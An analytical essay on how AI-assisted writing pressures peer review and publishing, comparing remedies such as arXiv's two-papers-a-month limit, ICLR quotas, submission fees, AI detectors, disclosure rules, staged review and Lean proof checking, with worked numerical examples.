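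When writing takes less effort, a literature moves towards the threshold, because authors who do no independent work save a larger share of their effort. Suppose a fifth of authors copy the AI, and a careful paper takes one unit of effort to write and another to research. Authors who copy skip the research, so each writes twice as many papers as a careful author, and a third of all papers repeat the AI. If the effort of writing halves, a copied paper takes half a unit and a careful one takes one and a half, so each copier writes three times as many. The share of papers that repeat the AI then rises to 43%, which is past the threshold at which the literature is captured.

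A captured summary is right as often as the AI, so it can still be more accurate than a single paper, for example if the AI is right 90% of the time and a careful paper only 80%. But the summary was almost always right before the capture, and now everyone who uses it makes the same mistakes. These mistakes are harder to notice because people who compare notes will find that they agree.

Kuhle cites evidence that different AI models also share errors. A study of more than 350 models found that, on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Switching to another company's model may therefore be a weak safeguard.

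It is harder to say how close any real field is to 37.5%. The threshold applies to the share of papers that adopt an AI's answer, but most papers with AI-written sentences may still report their authors' own experiments. If papers that use the AI adopt its answer only half the time and otherwise reach their own, the threshold for AI use doubles to 75%. The model may also overrate research done before AI, since human researchers who share a dataset or a supervisor make correlated errors too.

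No study has measured how often an AI referee rejects correct papers that contradict it. The models that Verma tested accepted so many papers that they would probably have let through most papers they disagreed with, along with most bad ones. An experiment could measure the risk directly by giving an AI referee equally sound papers, some that agree with the model's own answer and some that don't.

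Kuhle's simplest remedy is for summaries to draw on preprints, which no AI referee has filtered. This reverses the AI referee's effect and restores the 37.5% threshold, but can't raise it further. The remedy depends on preprint servers continuing to accept unreviewed papers. In October 2025, arXiv stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review, because of a surge of AI-generated ones. If the journals and conferences that review these papers use AI referees, those referees will also affect which of them appear on arXiv.

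A summarizer could also give less weight to papers that merely repeat the AI, but it would have to identify them first, and an AI detector can't tell whether an author did independent research.

### Verifying claims instead of imitating reviews

Because LLMs are better at finding errors than at judging worth, some proposals would have them verify individual claims instead of writing reviews. An editor has to take an AI's score of 6 out of 10 on trust, but can check its report that a dataset has 412 rows when the paper claims 450, that a reference doesn't exist, or that an analysis produces a different number when rerun. This also lets the editor see when the AI is wrong.

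*PaperDoctor* (2026) describes a system of this kind for authors with unfinished papers. It first screens the whole paper for surface problems, then sends each claim to a suitable checker, such as one for code, theory or references. Finally, it rebuilds and reruns some of the experiments, giving priority to the most important claims and to those it can test within its budget. Its developers describe the output as a diagnosis, not a verdict. Rerunning experiments could catch problems that no reader of the text would see, but large experiments are expensive to repeat, and software can't rerun a clinical trial.

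AI can also check human reviews. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) proposes starting with software that looks for unsupported criticisms, important omissions, and scores that don't match the reviewer's own reasoning, while reviewers and chairs keep their roles. ICLR tried something similar in 2025 in a randomised trial with more than 20,000 reviews. Kim, Deng and colleagues report that 27% of reviewers who received automatic feedback revised their reviews, making them longer and, according to judges who didn't know which version was which, more informative.

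Letting reviewers use LLMs for limited help with reports they sign has so far made little difference to decisions. In a randomised trial at ICML 2026, the acceptance rate differed by half a percentage point between papers whose reviewers could use LLMs in this way and those whose reviewers could not. NeurIPS's *AI reviewing experiment* builds an LLM into the review system and randomly assigns papers to reviewers who work without help, use the LLM freely, or follow more structured guidance. Area chairs then rate the reviews without knowing which kind they are reading.

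These trials mostly measure whether reviews improve. For premise 3, it would be more useful to measure how much time people spend per paper to catch a given number of real errors. A conference could estimate this by planting errors in a few volunteers' papers and logging reviewers' hours with and without the AI's list of possible problems.

### When authors run the same checks

Authors can use software to run any check that a journal can run with software. Fourie calculates the effect on a journal that has experts read a random quarter of its papers and uses a fast tool on the rest. If authors can easily fix whatever the tool flags, every paper passes it. When 20 out of 100 papers are good, the journal publishes about 16 good papers and 12 bad ones before authors have the tool, and all 20 good papers and 60 bad ones afterwards.

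In this example, the value of the journal's approval on Fourie's measure falls from 0.52 to 0.25. If the journal rejects the unread papers, the value is 0.84. Once everyone can pass the tool, rejecting unread papers makes approval more valuable whenever fewer than half of all papers are good. Before that, it did so only when fewer than about 41% were good.

If the fixes take some effort, only some authors will make them, and the value of approval then depends on how much it costs to get past the tool. An author pays for the fixes in advance, but they help only if the paper goes to the tool, which happens three times in four. Fixes that cost €300 are therefore worth making only if approval is worth at least €400 more than the publication fee. A better tool raises the value of approval only if it also makes papers more expensive to fix.

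Fourie assumes that the fixes change what the tool detects without improving the research, but Google's trial suggests that this is too pessimistic for some checks. The tool probably improved some ICML papers, since more than a third of the ICML authors who answered the survey corrected a significant error in their theory, and 31% ran entirely new experiments because of the tool's comments.

The assumption fits better when a problem is easier to hide than to solve. If a tool flags a result that depends on three unusual data points, one author might collect more data, while another might remove the sentence that mentions those points. Both papers would pass the check, and only a reader who asked for the data could tell them apart.

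## Limiting submissions and making checking cheaper

Requiring authors to share their data would help readers catch problems like this, but most institutions have started with remedies they can introduce faster, such as limiting how many documents each person may submit. Others try to detect AI text or change the order in which they read. These remedies address different steps in the argument for decline and burden different people.

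### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

On 1 October 2026 the preprint server arXiv began limiting everyone to two new submissions per calendar month, with at most three active at a time. It had received 40,363 submissions in September, up from 20,569 two years earlier and 9,869 in September 2016. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). arXiv relies on volunteer moderators, and they previously restricted only the rare person who submitted far more than anyone could write unaided. Boboris calls the new limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

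arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, which also had 22 weekdays. Submissions had grown by an average of 2.8% a month over the previous two years, so the limit did not visibly slow that growth. But one month is limited evidence, and nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the limit.

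A limit can only remove papers from people who exceed it. Suppose 30,000 people submit one paper in a month, 3,000 submit two, and 500 submit eight, for a total of 40,000 papers. A monthly limit of two would remove six papers from each of the 500 people, or 3,000 papers in all, which is 7.5% of the total. If submissions then grew by 2.8% a month, they would return to 40,000 in under three months.

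The limit may still help the moderators. Gault (2026) reports that Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says a relatively small share of authors send many poor papers and take up far too much of the moderators' time, so good papers can wait for days or weeks. If each paper from the 500 most frequent submitters takes four times as long to moderate as other papers, the limit removes 7.5% of the papers but 23% of the work. The wait for approval would therefore be a better test of the limit than the number of submissions.

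arXiv counts papers against the person who submits them and not against every author. Large collaborations can get around the limit by having different co-authors submit, as telescoper (2026) points out. A group of five could post ten papers a month, while someone working alone can post two.

Avasthi (2026) objects that rejected submissions also count towards the limit, and that how fast science enters the record now depends on how much time moderators have. A researcher whose AI tools run analyses overnight might have a new result every few days. Avasthi describes the limit fairly, but 24 papers a year is a lot for one person, and a delayed paper can still be submitted later. arXiv also complains that some authors split one study into several thin papers. The limit gives them a reason to combine the parts, which would also save readers time.

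Another arXiv restriction mainly affects newcomers. Since January 2026, a new author has needed an endorsement from an established one; before that, an academic email address was enough. A researcher who knows nobody in the field has to find a stranger willing to endorse them.

### Quotas at conferences

Machine learning conferences are growing even faster. NeurIPS received 30,709 submissions in 2026, up 42% in a year, and ICLR 2027 looks likely to receive more than 60,000, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*.

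ICLR 2027 allows each author at most 20 papers. At most one of these can be a paper with no author eligible to review because none has published at a major machine learning venue. If authors still exceed either limit when they submit their full papers, ICLR rejects their papers at random until they are within it. A professor who is on 24 papers would lose four, and one of those could be a student's only submission.

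The quota of 20 affects almost nobody, since fewer than 0.2% of ICLR's authors exceeded that number in the previous cycle. *Change the Funnel* simulates the rule for new authors, using a model fitted to the two NeurIPS experiments. In the simulation, the rule blocks 3.6% of papers and saves about 4% of reviewers' hours. Newcomers to the field make up 29% of the pool but lead 76% of the blocked papers. The conference's choices don't improve, because in the model authors with a past acceptance are only about a tenth of a standard deviation more able than the rest.

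Stricter limits save more time. If each lead author could submit only the two papers they rated highest, reviewers would save 24% of their hours, but about 6% of the papers in the top 3% would never reach a reviewer.

These results depend on the assumption that newcomers are as able as everyone else, and the model leaves out low-effort papers. If much of the recent growth comes from people submitting careless AI-written work, the rule for new authors would do better than the simulation suggests. ICLR also has a different reason for the rule, which is to find enough reviewers. Its chairs say that much of the recent rise comes from papers with no author qualified to review. About a fifth of the 2026 submissions had no author who could review other papers in return.

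After review, ICLR also publishes the authors' names on every paper, including the rejected ones. The policy is old, but the chairs consider it especially valuable now because they think people who ask for a reviewer's time should be willing to stand by their paper in public. Like a signature on a court filing, the policy discourages careless work without stopping anyone from submitting, though it is less of a deterrent to authors with no reputation to protect.

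### Charging authors

A submission fee remains a deterrent when AI makes papers easier to write, because the fee stays the same. According to IJCAI's *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025), IJCAI-ECAI 2026, a large general AI conference, charged $100 per submission but waived the fee for "primary" papers, whose authors had submitted nothing else. A newcomer with one paper paid nothing, while a laboratory with twenty papers could owe up to $2,000.

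All the money goes to rewarding reviewers, according to IJCAI's *Principles of Peer Review and Recognition*. If each paper gets three reviews of two hours each, $100 comes to about $17 per hour of reviewing. That is well below what most experts earn, but reviewers usually get nothing. ICML offers free registration to the top quarter of its reviewers, and it may reject the papers of reviewers who neglect their duties.

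A fee deters an author when it is higher than the value of acceptance multiplied by the chance of getting it. This sorts papers well only if authors value acceptance about equally. Some business schools pay bonuses for publications, so consider three authors:

| Paper | Chance of acceptance | Value of acceptance | Average gain before any fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, no bonus | 20% | $2,000 | $400 |
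| Weak, no bonus | 5% | $2,000 | $100 |
| Weak, large bonus | 5% | $10,000 | $500 |

A $150 fee stops only the weak paper whose author gets no bonus. Any fee that stops the weak paper whose author does get one also stops the good paper. Refunding the fee for accepted papers doesn't solve this, because four out of five good papers are still rejected.

Refunding the fee for every paper that reaches reviewers would work better. Suppose the fee is $750 and an editor sends 80% of good papers and 30% of weak ones to review. The author with the good paper expects to lose $150 in fees and still gains $250 on average. The author with the bonus, whose paper is weak, expects to lose $525, more than the $500 the attempt is worth. But every author then has to pay $750 up front, and a journal that keeps the fees for papers it rejects without review has a reason to reject more of them.

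Economic theory is more favourable to fees than this example suggests. Achim cites models in which well-chosen fees prevent the losses from an AI-driven rise in submissions. In the simplest version of Achim's own model, which has two kinds of researcher, a fee that rises with a paper's scope can give the editor the same result as seeing quality directly, once writing is easy enough. But researchers in that model differ only in the quality of their work, not in what they can afford.

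Submission fees and slow decisions both discourage authors with poor prospects, but a fee can also pay for reading, while an author's wait benefits nobody. Like fees for public services, submission fees fall hardest on people with little money. A waiver for authors who submit only one paper protects newcomers better than a flat charge does.

### What a detector's flag shows

Editors could also try to detect AI-written papers. Gartenberg and colleagues used a detector called Pangram, and they cite an independent evaluation of it by the economists Jabarian and Imas. Pangram wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of human texts and missed between 0.45% and 3.8% of AI texts. The AI texts came from 2025 models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, so the rates may differ for newer models or for text that a person has reworked.

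Suppose a journal receives 10,000 submissions, 3,000 of them written by AI, and its detector flags 0.1% of the human papers and misses 4% of the AI ones.

| | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,880 | 7 |
| Not flagged | 120 | 6,993 |

More than 99.7% of the flags are correct, but that share would be lower if AI writing were rare. If only 100 of the 10,000 papers were AI-written, the detector would catch 96 and wrongly flag about 10 others, so nearly one flag in ten would be false. In either case, a handful of people would be falsely accused and could hardly prove it. Gartenberg and colleagues avoided this by using the scores only to study trends across thousands of texts.

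Correctly flagging a paper as AI-written doesn't show whether its research is sound. If, say, 60% of human-written papers and 40% of AI-written ones were sound, a flagged paper could still be sound.

| | Sound | Unsound | Share sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 5,400 | 4,600 | 54% |
| Flagged | 1,156 | 1,731 | 40% |
| Not flagged | 4,244 | 2,869 | 60% |

If the journal rejects every paper the detector flags, it turns away 38% of the unsound papers and 21% of the sound ones. Rejecting the same number at random would remove 29% of each. The detector does somewhat better than chance, but only because AI-written papers are weaker on average in this example. The journal would reject a sound paper whose author used an LLM to fix the English, and it would miss an invented experiment that the author wrote up by hand.

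Detection is more useful to an institution that cares who wrote a text as well as about its content. Readers of *Clarkesworld* want stories by people, and a court wants a witness's own memories. *Clarkesworld* has reopened to submissions and says it can adequately tell human stories from AI ones. But Schneier and Sanders argue on the blog Schneier on Security that human editors and software are unlikely to remain able to do this as AI improves, and that publications wanting only human writing will have to accept work only from authors they trust. That would shut out unknown writers.

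arXiv's one-year ban for authors who leave in evidence of unchecked LLM output does not depend on a detector. Research integrity experts welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

Software can look up most references, but the databases it searches leave out some genuine works, such as certain books and web pages. If 40,000 papers a month have 40 references each, there are 1.6 million references to check. Even if software left only 1% of them unresolved, people would have to check 16,000 a month. arXiv would also have to treat accused authors fairly. If one paper in a hundred contained an invented reference, it would have to decide on 400 suspensions a month, and its moderators already have too little time.

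### Disclosure rules

Institutions can also ask authors to say whether they used AI. ICLR (2025) required authors and reviewers for its 2026 conference to disclose any use of an LLM and held them responsible for the LLM's output. arXiv allows authors to use AI as long as they disclose it and the research meets arXiv's standards.

An author who discloses AI use gains little and may lose a lot. If editors judge papers with a disclosure more harshly, authors do better by staying silent, and only the honest ones are penalized. An institution can use a detector to look for undisclosed use, but the detector will make errors.

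Disclosure also doesn't reduce the number of papers, as Gartenberg and colleagues point out. They disclosed light AI copyediting in their own editorial, which scored about 0.09 on Pangram's scale, within the range they use for little or no AI text. A disclosure like that gives readers almost no reason to read a paper differently.

Asking authors what they checked would be more useful. A statement such as "I opened all 40 references and reran the main analysis" gives readers something to test, and anyone who makes it falsely has told a specific lie. Courts have moved in this direction by asking filers to verify that the cases they cite exist.

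### Twenty quick readings or three careful ones

NeurIPS reviewers spent about 184,000 hours on the 2026 submissions if each review took two hours, and three quarters of those hours went to papers that the conference rejected. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* proposes spending a little time on every paper and a lot on only a few. For every 1,000 submissions, the process would work like this:

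1. An AI check, which a conference could leave out, turns back the 200 papers with the most basic problems.
2. An LLM drafts a short summary of each remaining paper under four fixed headings (the problem, the idea, the claimed result and the evidence), and the authors correct it.
3. Each submission names one of its authors as a reader. Readers rank summaries in sets of ten, and twenty readers see each summary.
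4. Three readers review each of the top 300 papers in full and check whether they deliver what the summary claimed. The conference accepts 245.

The advantage comes from averaging. In the model, readers' judgments contain random error with variance *v*, relative to the variance in the papers' quality. The average of *n* independent judgments has a correlation with quality of 1/√(1 + *v*/*n*). For full reviews, *v* is 2.45, so one review has a correlation of 0.54, and the average of three reviews, which take six hours in total, has a correlation of 0.74.

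Ranking ten summaries takes about an hour, or six minutes each, so twenty readings of one summary take two hours. If a reading were as accurate as a full review, the average of twenty would have a correlation of about 0.94. If each reading were three times as noisy, the correlation would still be about 0.86. These figures don't account for the small amount of information lost by ranking summaries instead of scoring them.

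In the full simulation, readers spend 3.4 hours per submission instead of 6. A paper ranked between the top 3% and the top 10% is accepted 95.5% of the time, compared with 74% now. At NeurIPS 2026, this would save about 80,000 hours, minus as much as 15,000 hours for authors to spend half an hour correcting each summary.

Some of the gain is possible without a new system. Much of the randomness in which top papers get recognized comes from the chairs who choose papers for talks and special mention. If the chairs followed the reviewers' average scores, a paper in the top 0.5% would get that recognition 66% of the time instead of 37%. The proposed system would raise this to 97%.

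The averaging works only if readers make different mistakes. In one test, *Change the Funnel* assumes that everyone who reads a paper shares part of the error, and the 95.5% falls to 81.5%. This problem would be worse if readers asked an LLM to rank the summaries, as many reviewers already use one for full reviews. Rankings from the same model share many mistakes, so averaging twenty of them could be little more accurate than using one.

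No conference has tried the whole system, but ALMA, an observatory in Chile, has a long record with one part of it. Astronomers who apply for telescope time there each rank ten rival proposals. Across five rounds of applications and more than 8,000 proposals, the results followed much the same patterns as those of expert panels. But a machine learning paper is harder to judge from a summary than a telescope proposal, which is already short. *Change the Funnel* also warns that summaries may favour work that is easy to describe and hard to dispute.

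Of every 1,000 papers, the 700 that don't reach the final stage would get no written review. Their authors would get an automatic report and, if readers had ranked their summary, its average position. The lack of a review would matter most to newcomers without experienced colleagues, since reviews may be the only expert comments they get. But newcomers could submit on the same terms as everyone else, and every submission would bring a reader, so reading capacity would grow with the number of papers.

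ICML 2026 uses a simpler method to pick out papers that area chairs should look at more closely. Authors with several submissions rank their own papers, and the system flags those where the ranking differs a lot from the reviewers' scores. An author can't rank every paper first, so it is harder to exaggerate in a ranking than in a cover letter.

### Authors who volunteer for rejection

Authors usually have some idea of which of their papers are weak. In *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?*, Tang, Handfield and Garcia (2026) ask whether authors would accept a random chance of rejection before review to reduce reviewers' workload. They present this as a thought experiment, not a policy.

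In Tang and colleagues' model, reviewers make smaller errors when they have fewer papers. If a share *w* of papers goes to review, the typical error shrinks to *w* to the power β times its original size. They mostly set β at 8. If every author accepted a 10% chance of rejection, 90% of papers would go to review, and errors would shrink to 0.9⁸, or 43%, of their original size. If β were 1, errors would shrink only to 90%, and the conference would have rejected a tenth of its good papers for a small gain in accuracy.

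A value of 8 seems high. It would mean that giving a reviewer nine papers instead of ten more than halves the size of their errors, and few people read that much better with one fewer paper. Tang and colleagues use ICLR data from 2017 to 2025 to support the idea that errors grow with a conference's size, but they acknowledge that precise estimates are difficult.

In equilibrium, authors volunteer only if their papers fall below a certain quality. These authors have little chance of acceptance, so they give up little, and they benefit as readers when the journal publishes better papers. How many volunteer depends on how much authors care about the literature compared with their own publications. Volunteering achieves almost none of the possible gain when authors put 90% of the weight on their own publications, and more than 80% of it when they put 10% there.

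This is poorly suited to the problem AI has created. A person who submits eight quickly written papers in a month presumably cares more about the count than about what others will read. The volunteers would more likely be conscientious authors, including some who underrate their own good work.

Some funders have tried a different kind of lottery, the partial lottery, which Tang and colleagues mention as a precedent. A panel rejects weak proposals, may fund the clearly best ones, and draws lots among the rest. This takes less of the panel's time than arguing over nearly identical scores, but it doesn't help the panel find better proposals. In the example of grant proposals with bunched scores, a panel awarding 16 grants found 4.5 of the 10 outstanding proposals on average, while a lottery among all 100 would have picked 1.6. Lots should therefore decide only between proposals that the panel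 can't tell apart.

A partial lottery can also be fairer to unknown applicants, because panels can't favour a famous name once the draw begins. But it gives people more reason to apply repeatedly, so a funder would probably need to limit applications as well.

### Records the author can't edit

Unlike these remedies, institutions asking authors for claims in an easily tested form would make it quicker to find out whether a particular claim is true. If a 30-reference report links each claim to the exact passage that supports it, checking a reference might take one minute instead of five. If three of the 30 references are false, a reader who checks ten at random has about a 72% chance of finding at least one of them, and the links would cut the time this takes from 50 minutes to ten. Adding the links takes the writer little time if they have opened the sources.

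The evidence has to be kept where the author can't change it. In *Mata*, a rule requiring links to a public court database would have exposed the invented cases at once. But many decisions are in subscription databases, so such a rule will favour people who can pay unless public money funds open records.

Requiring research data has the same limit. When a journal requires data and code, reviewers can rerun an analysis and find calculation errors or results that depend on a few unusual points. This does less to prevent fraud, because an author who can invent an experiment with an LLM can also have it generate matching data. Data from an outside source, such as a hospital registry or a telescope's archive, are much harder to fake. Strict sharing rules would also burden researchers who work with confidential records, and small teams with nobody to tidy their code.

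Forms with fixed fields make checking easier by putting the same facts in the same place. The four headings in *Change the Funnel* do this, as does the Dutch plan to ask homeowners to check the recorded features of their homes. An LLM can fill in a form as easily as write a letter, but each entry is quick to check.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Checking has become easiest in mathematics. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical definitions, theorems and proofs. Its kernel, a small program, checks whether every step of a proof follows from earlier steps and a few basic axioms. If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem is correct as stated, regardless of how fluent the text is or whether a professor, a student or an AI system wrote the proof.

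Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. In Lean, for example, 3 - 5 equals 0 for natural numbers, which can't be negative, so a careless formula may not mean what its author intended. A theorem can also be true only because nothing satisfies its conditions. But a reader can check a statement and its definitions much faster than an 80-page proof.

Suppose a referee needs 40 hours for a difficult paper, 34 to verify the proof and 6 to decide whether the result is interesting. If Lean has already checked the proof, the referee spends one hour on the statement and the same 6 on the result. That makes 7 hours per paper, so the referee can handle almost six times as many. If AI increases the number of papers tenfold, the referee is overloaded again, and most of the remaining work is judgment that Lean can't provide.

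So premise 3 of the argument for decline, that checking has not become easier at the same rate as writing, is wrong about the correctness of formal proofs. Formal proofs largely remove one of the two losses in step 5, false results getting through, but the other, good results going unread, may get worse. In the newsletter *No. 028*, Torres (2026) mentions a warning that the next generation of mathematical paper mills, businesses that sell papers to people who need publications, will produce correct proofs instead of fraudulent ones. A journal can't reject such a paper for being false, so it has to judge whether anyone needs the theorem, which a proof checker can't do.

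Mathematicians also have to decide what a proof shows about its author. Harlev (2026), in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, describes how opinion shifted within about half a year from thinking that AI can't do research mathematics to accepting that it can solve many small and medium-sized problems and some long-standing ones. Proving a hard theorem used to take enough skill and effort to be good evidence of ability. A hiring committee that still counts theorems has the same problem as an employer who still gives weight to tailored cover letters, because AI may have done the work.

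Harlev, a doctoral student at Cornell University, wants institutions to announce now which kinds of mathematical work they will reward. Hiring committees, for instance, should name in their next job listings the activities they expect to stay valuable, and then give those activities weight in their decisions. Waiting to announce this hurts early-career mathematicians most, since they have to choose what to work on before they know what will count. Clear explanation and a good choice of problems seem obvious candidates, but a committee can judge them only by careful reading.

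Few other fields can copy the method. A kernel can verify that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that a patient took the drug or that a stream floods. Writing a proof in Lean also takes extra work, particularly in areas where nobody has formalised the background definitions. Mathematicians with access to good AI models can use them to do much of that work.

### Which remedy fits which failure

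An institution needs to know what is going wrong before it chooses a remedy. Limiting submissions would do little to help a grant panel choose among proposals that all look excellent, and an arXiv moderator sorting hundreds of papers with little substance would get little help from better data-sharing rules.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Failure it leaves | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
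| Limit per person | A few people take most of the readers' time | Many people each send a little more | Prolific authors who work alone |
| Rule based on past acceptance | Too few qualified reviewers | Inaccurate reviews | Newcomers |
| Submission fee | Authors ignore the cost of reading | Weak papers from authors who gain a lot from publishing | People with little money |
| AI detector | Readers want human writing and can't recognise it | Unsound work by people | Wrongly flagged authors, and sound authors who used AI |
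| Disclosure | Readers don't know which tools an author used | Volume, and authors who stay silent | Honest authors |
| Staged review | Careful reading goes to papers with no chance | Mistakes that all readers share | Authors who get no written review |
| Partial lottery | Panels spend time on differences they can't see | Bunched scores | Strong applicants who lose the draw |
| Linked sources and open data | False claims take too long to check | Invented data | Authors, and whoever pays for open records |
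| Proof checker | False proofs | Correct results that nobody needs | Authors who have to formalise their work |
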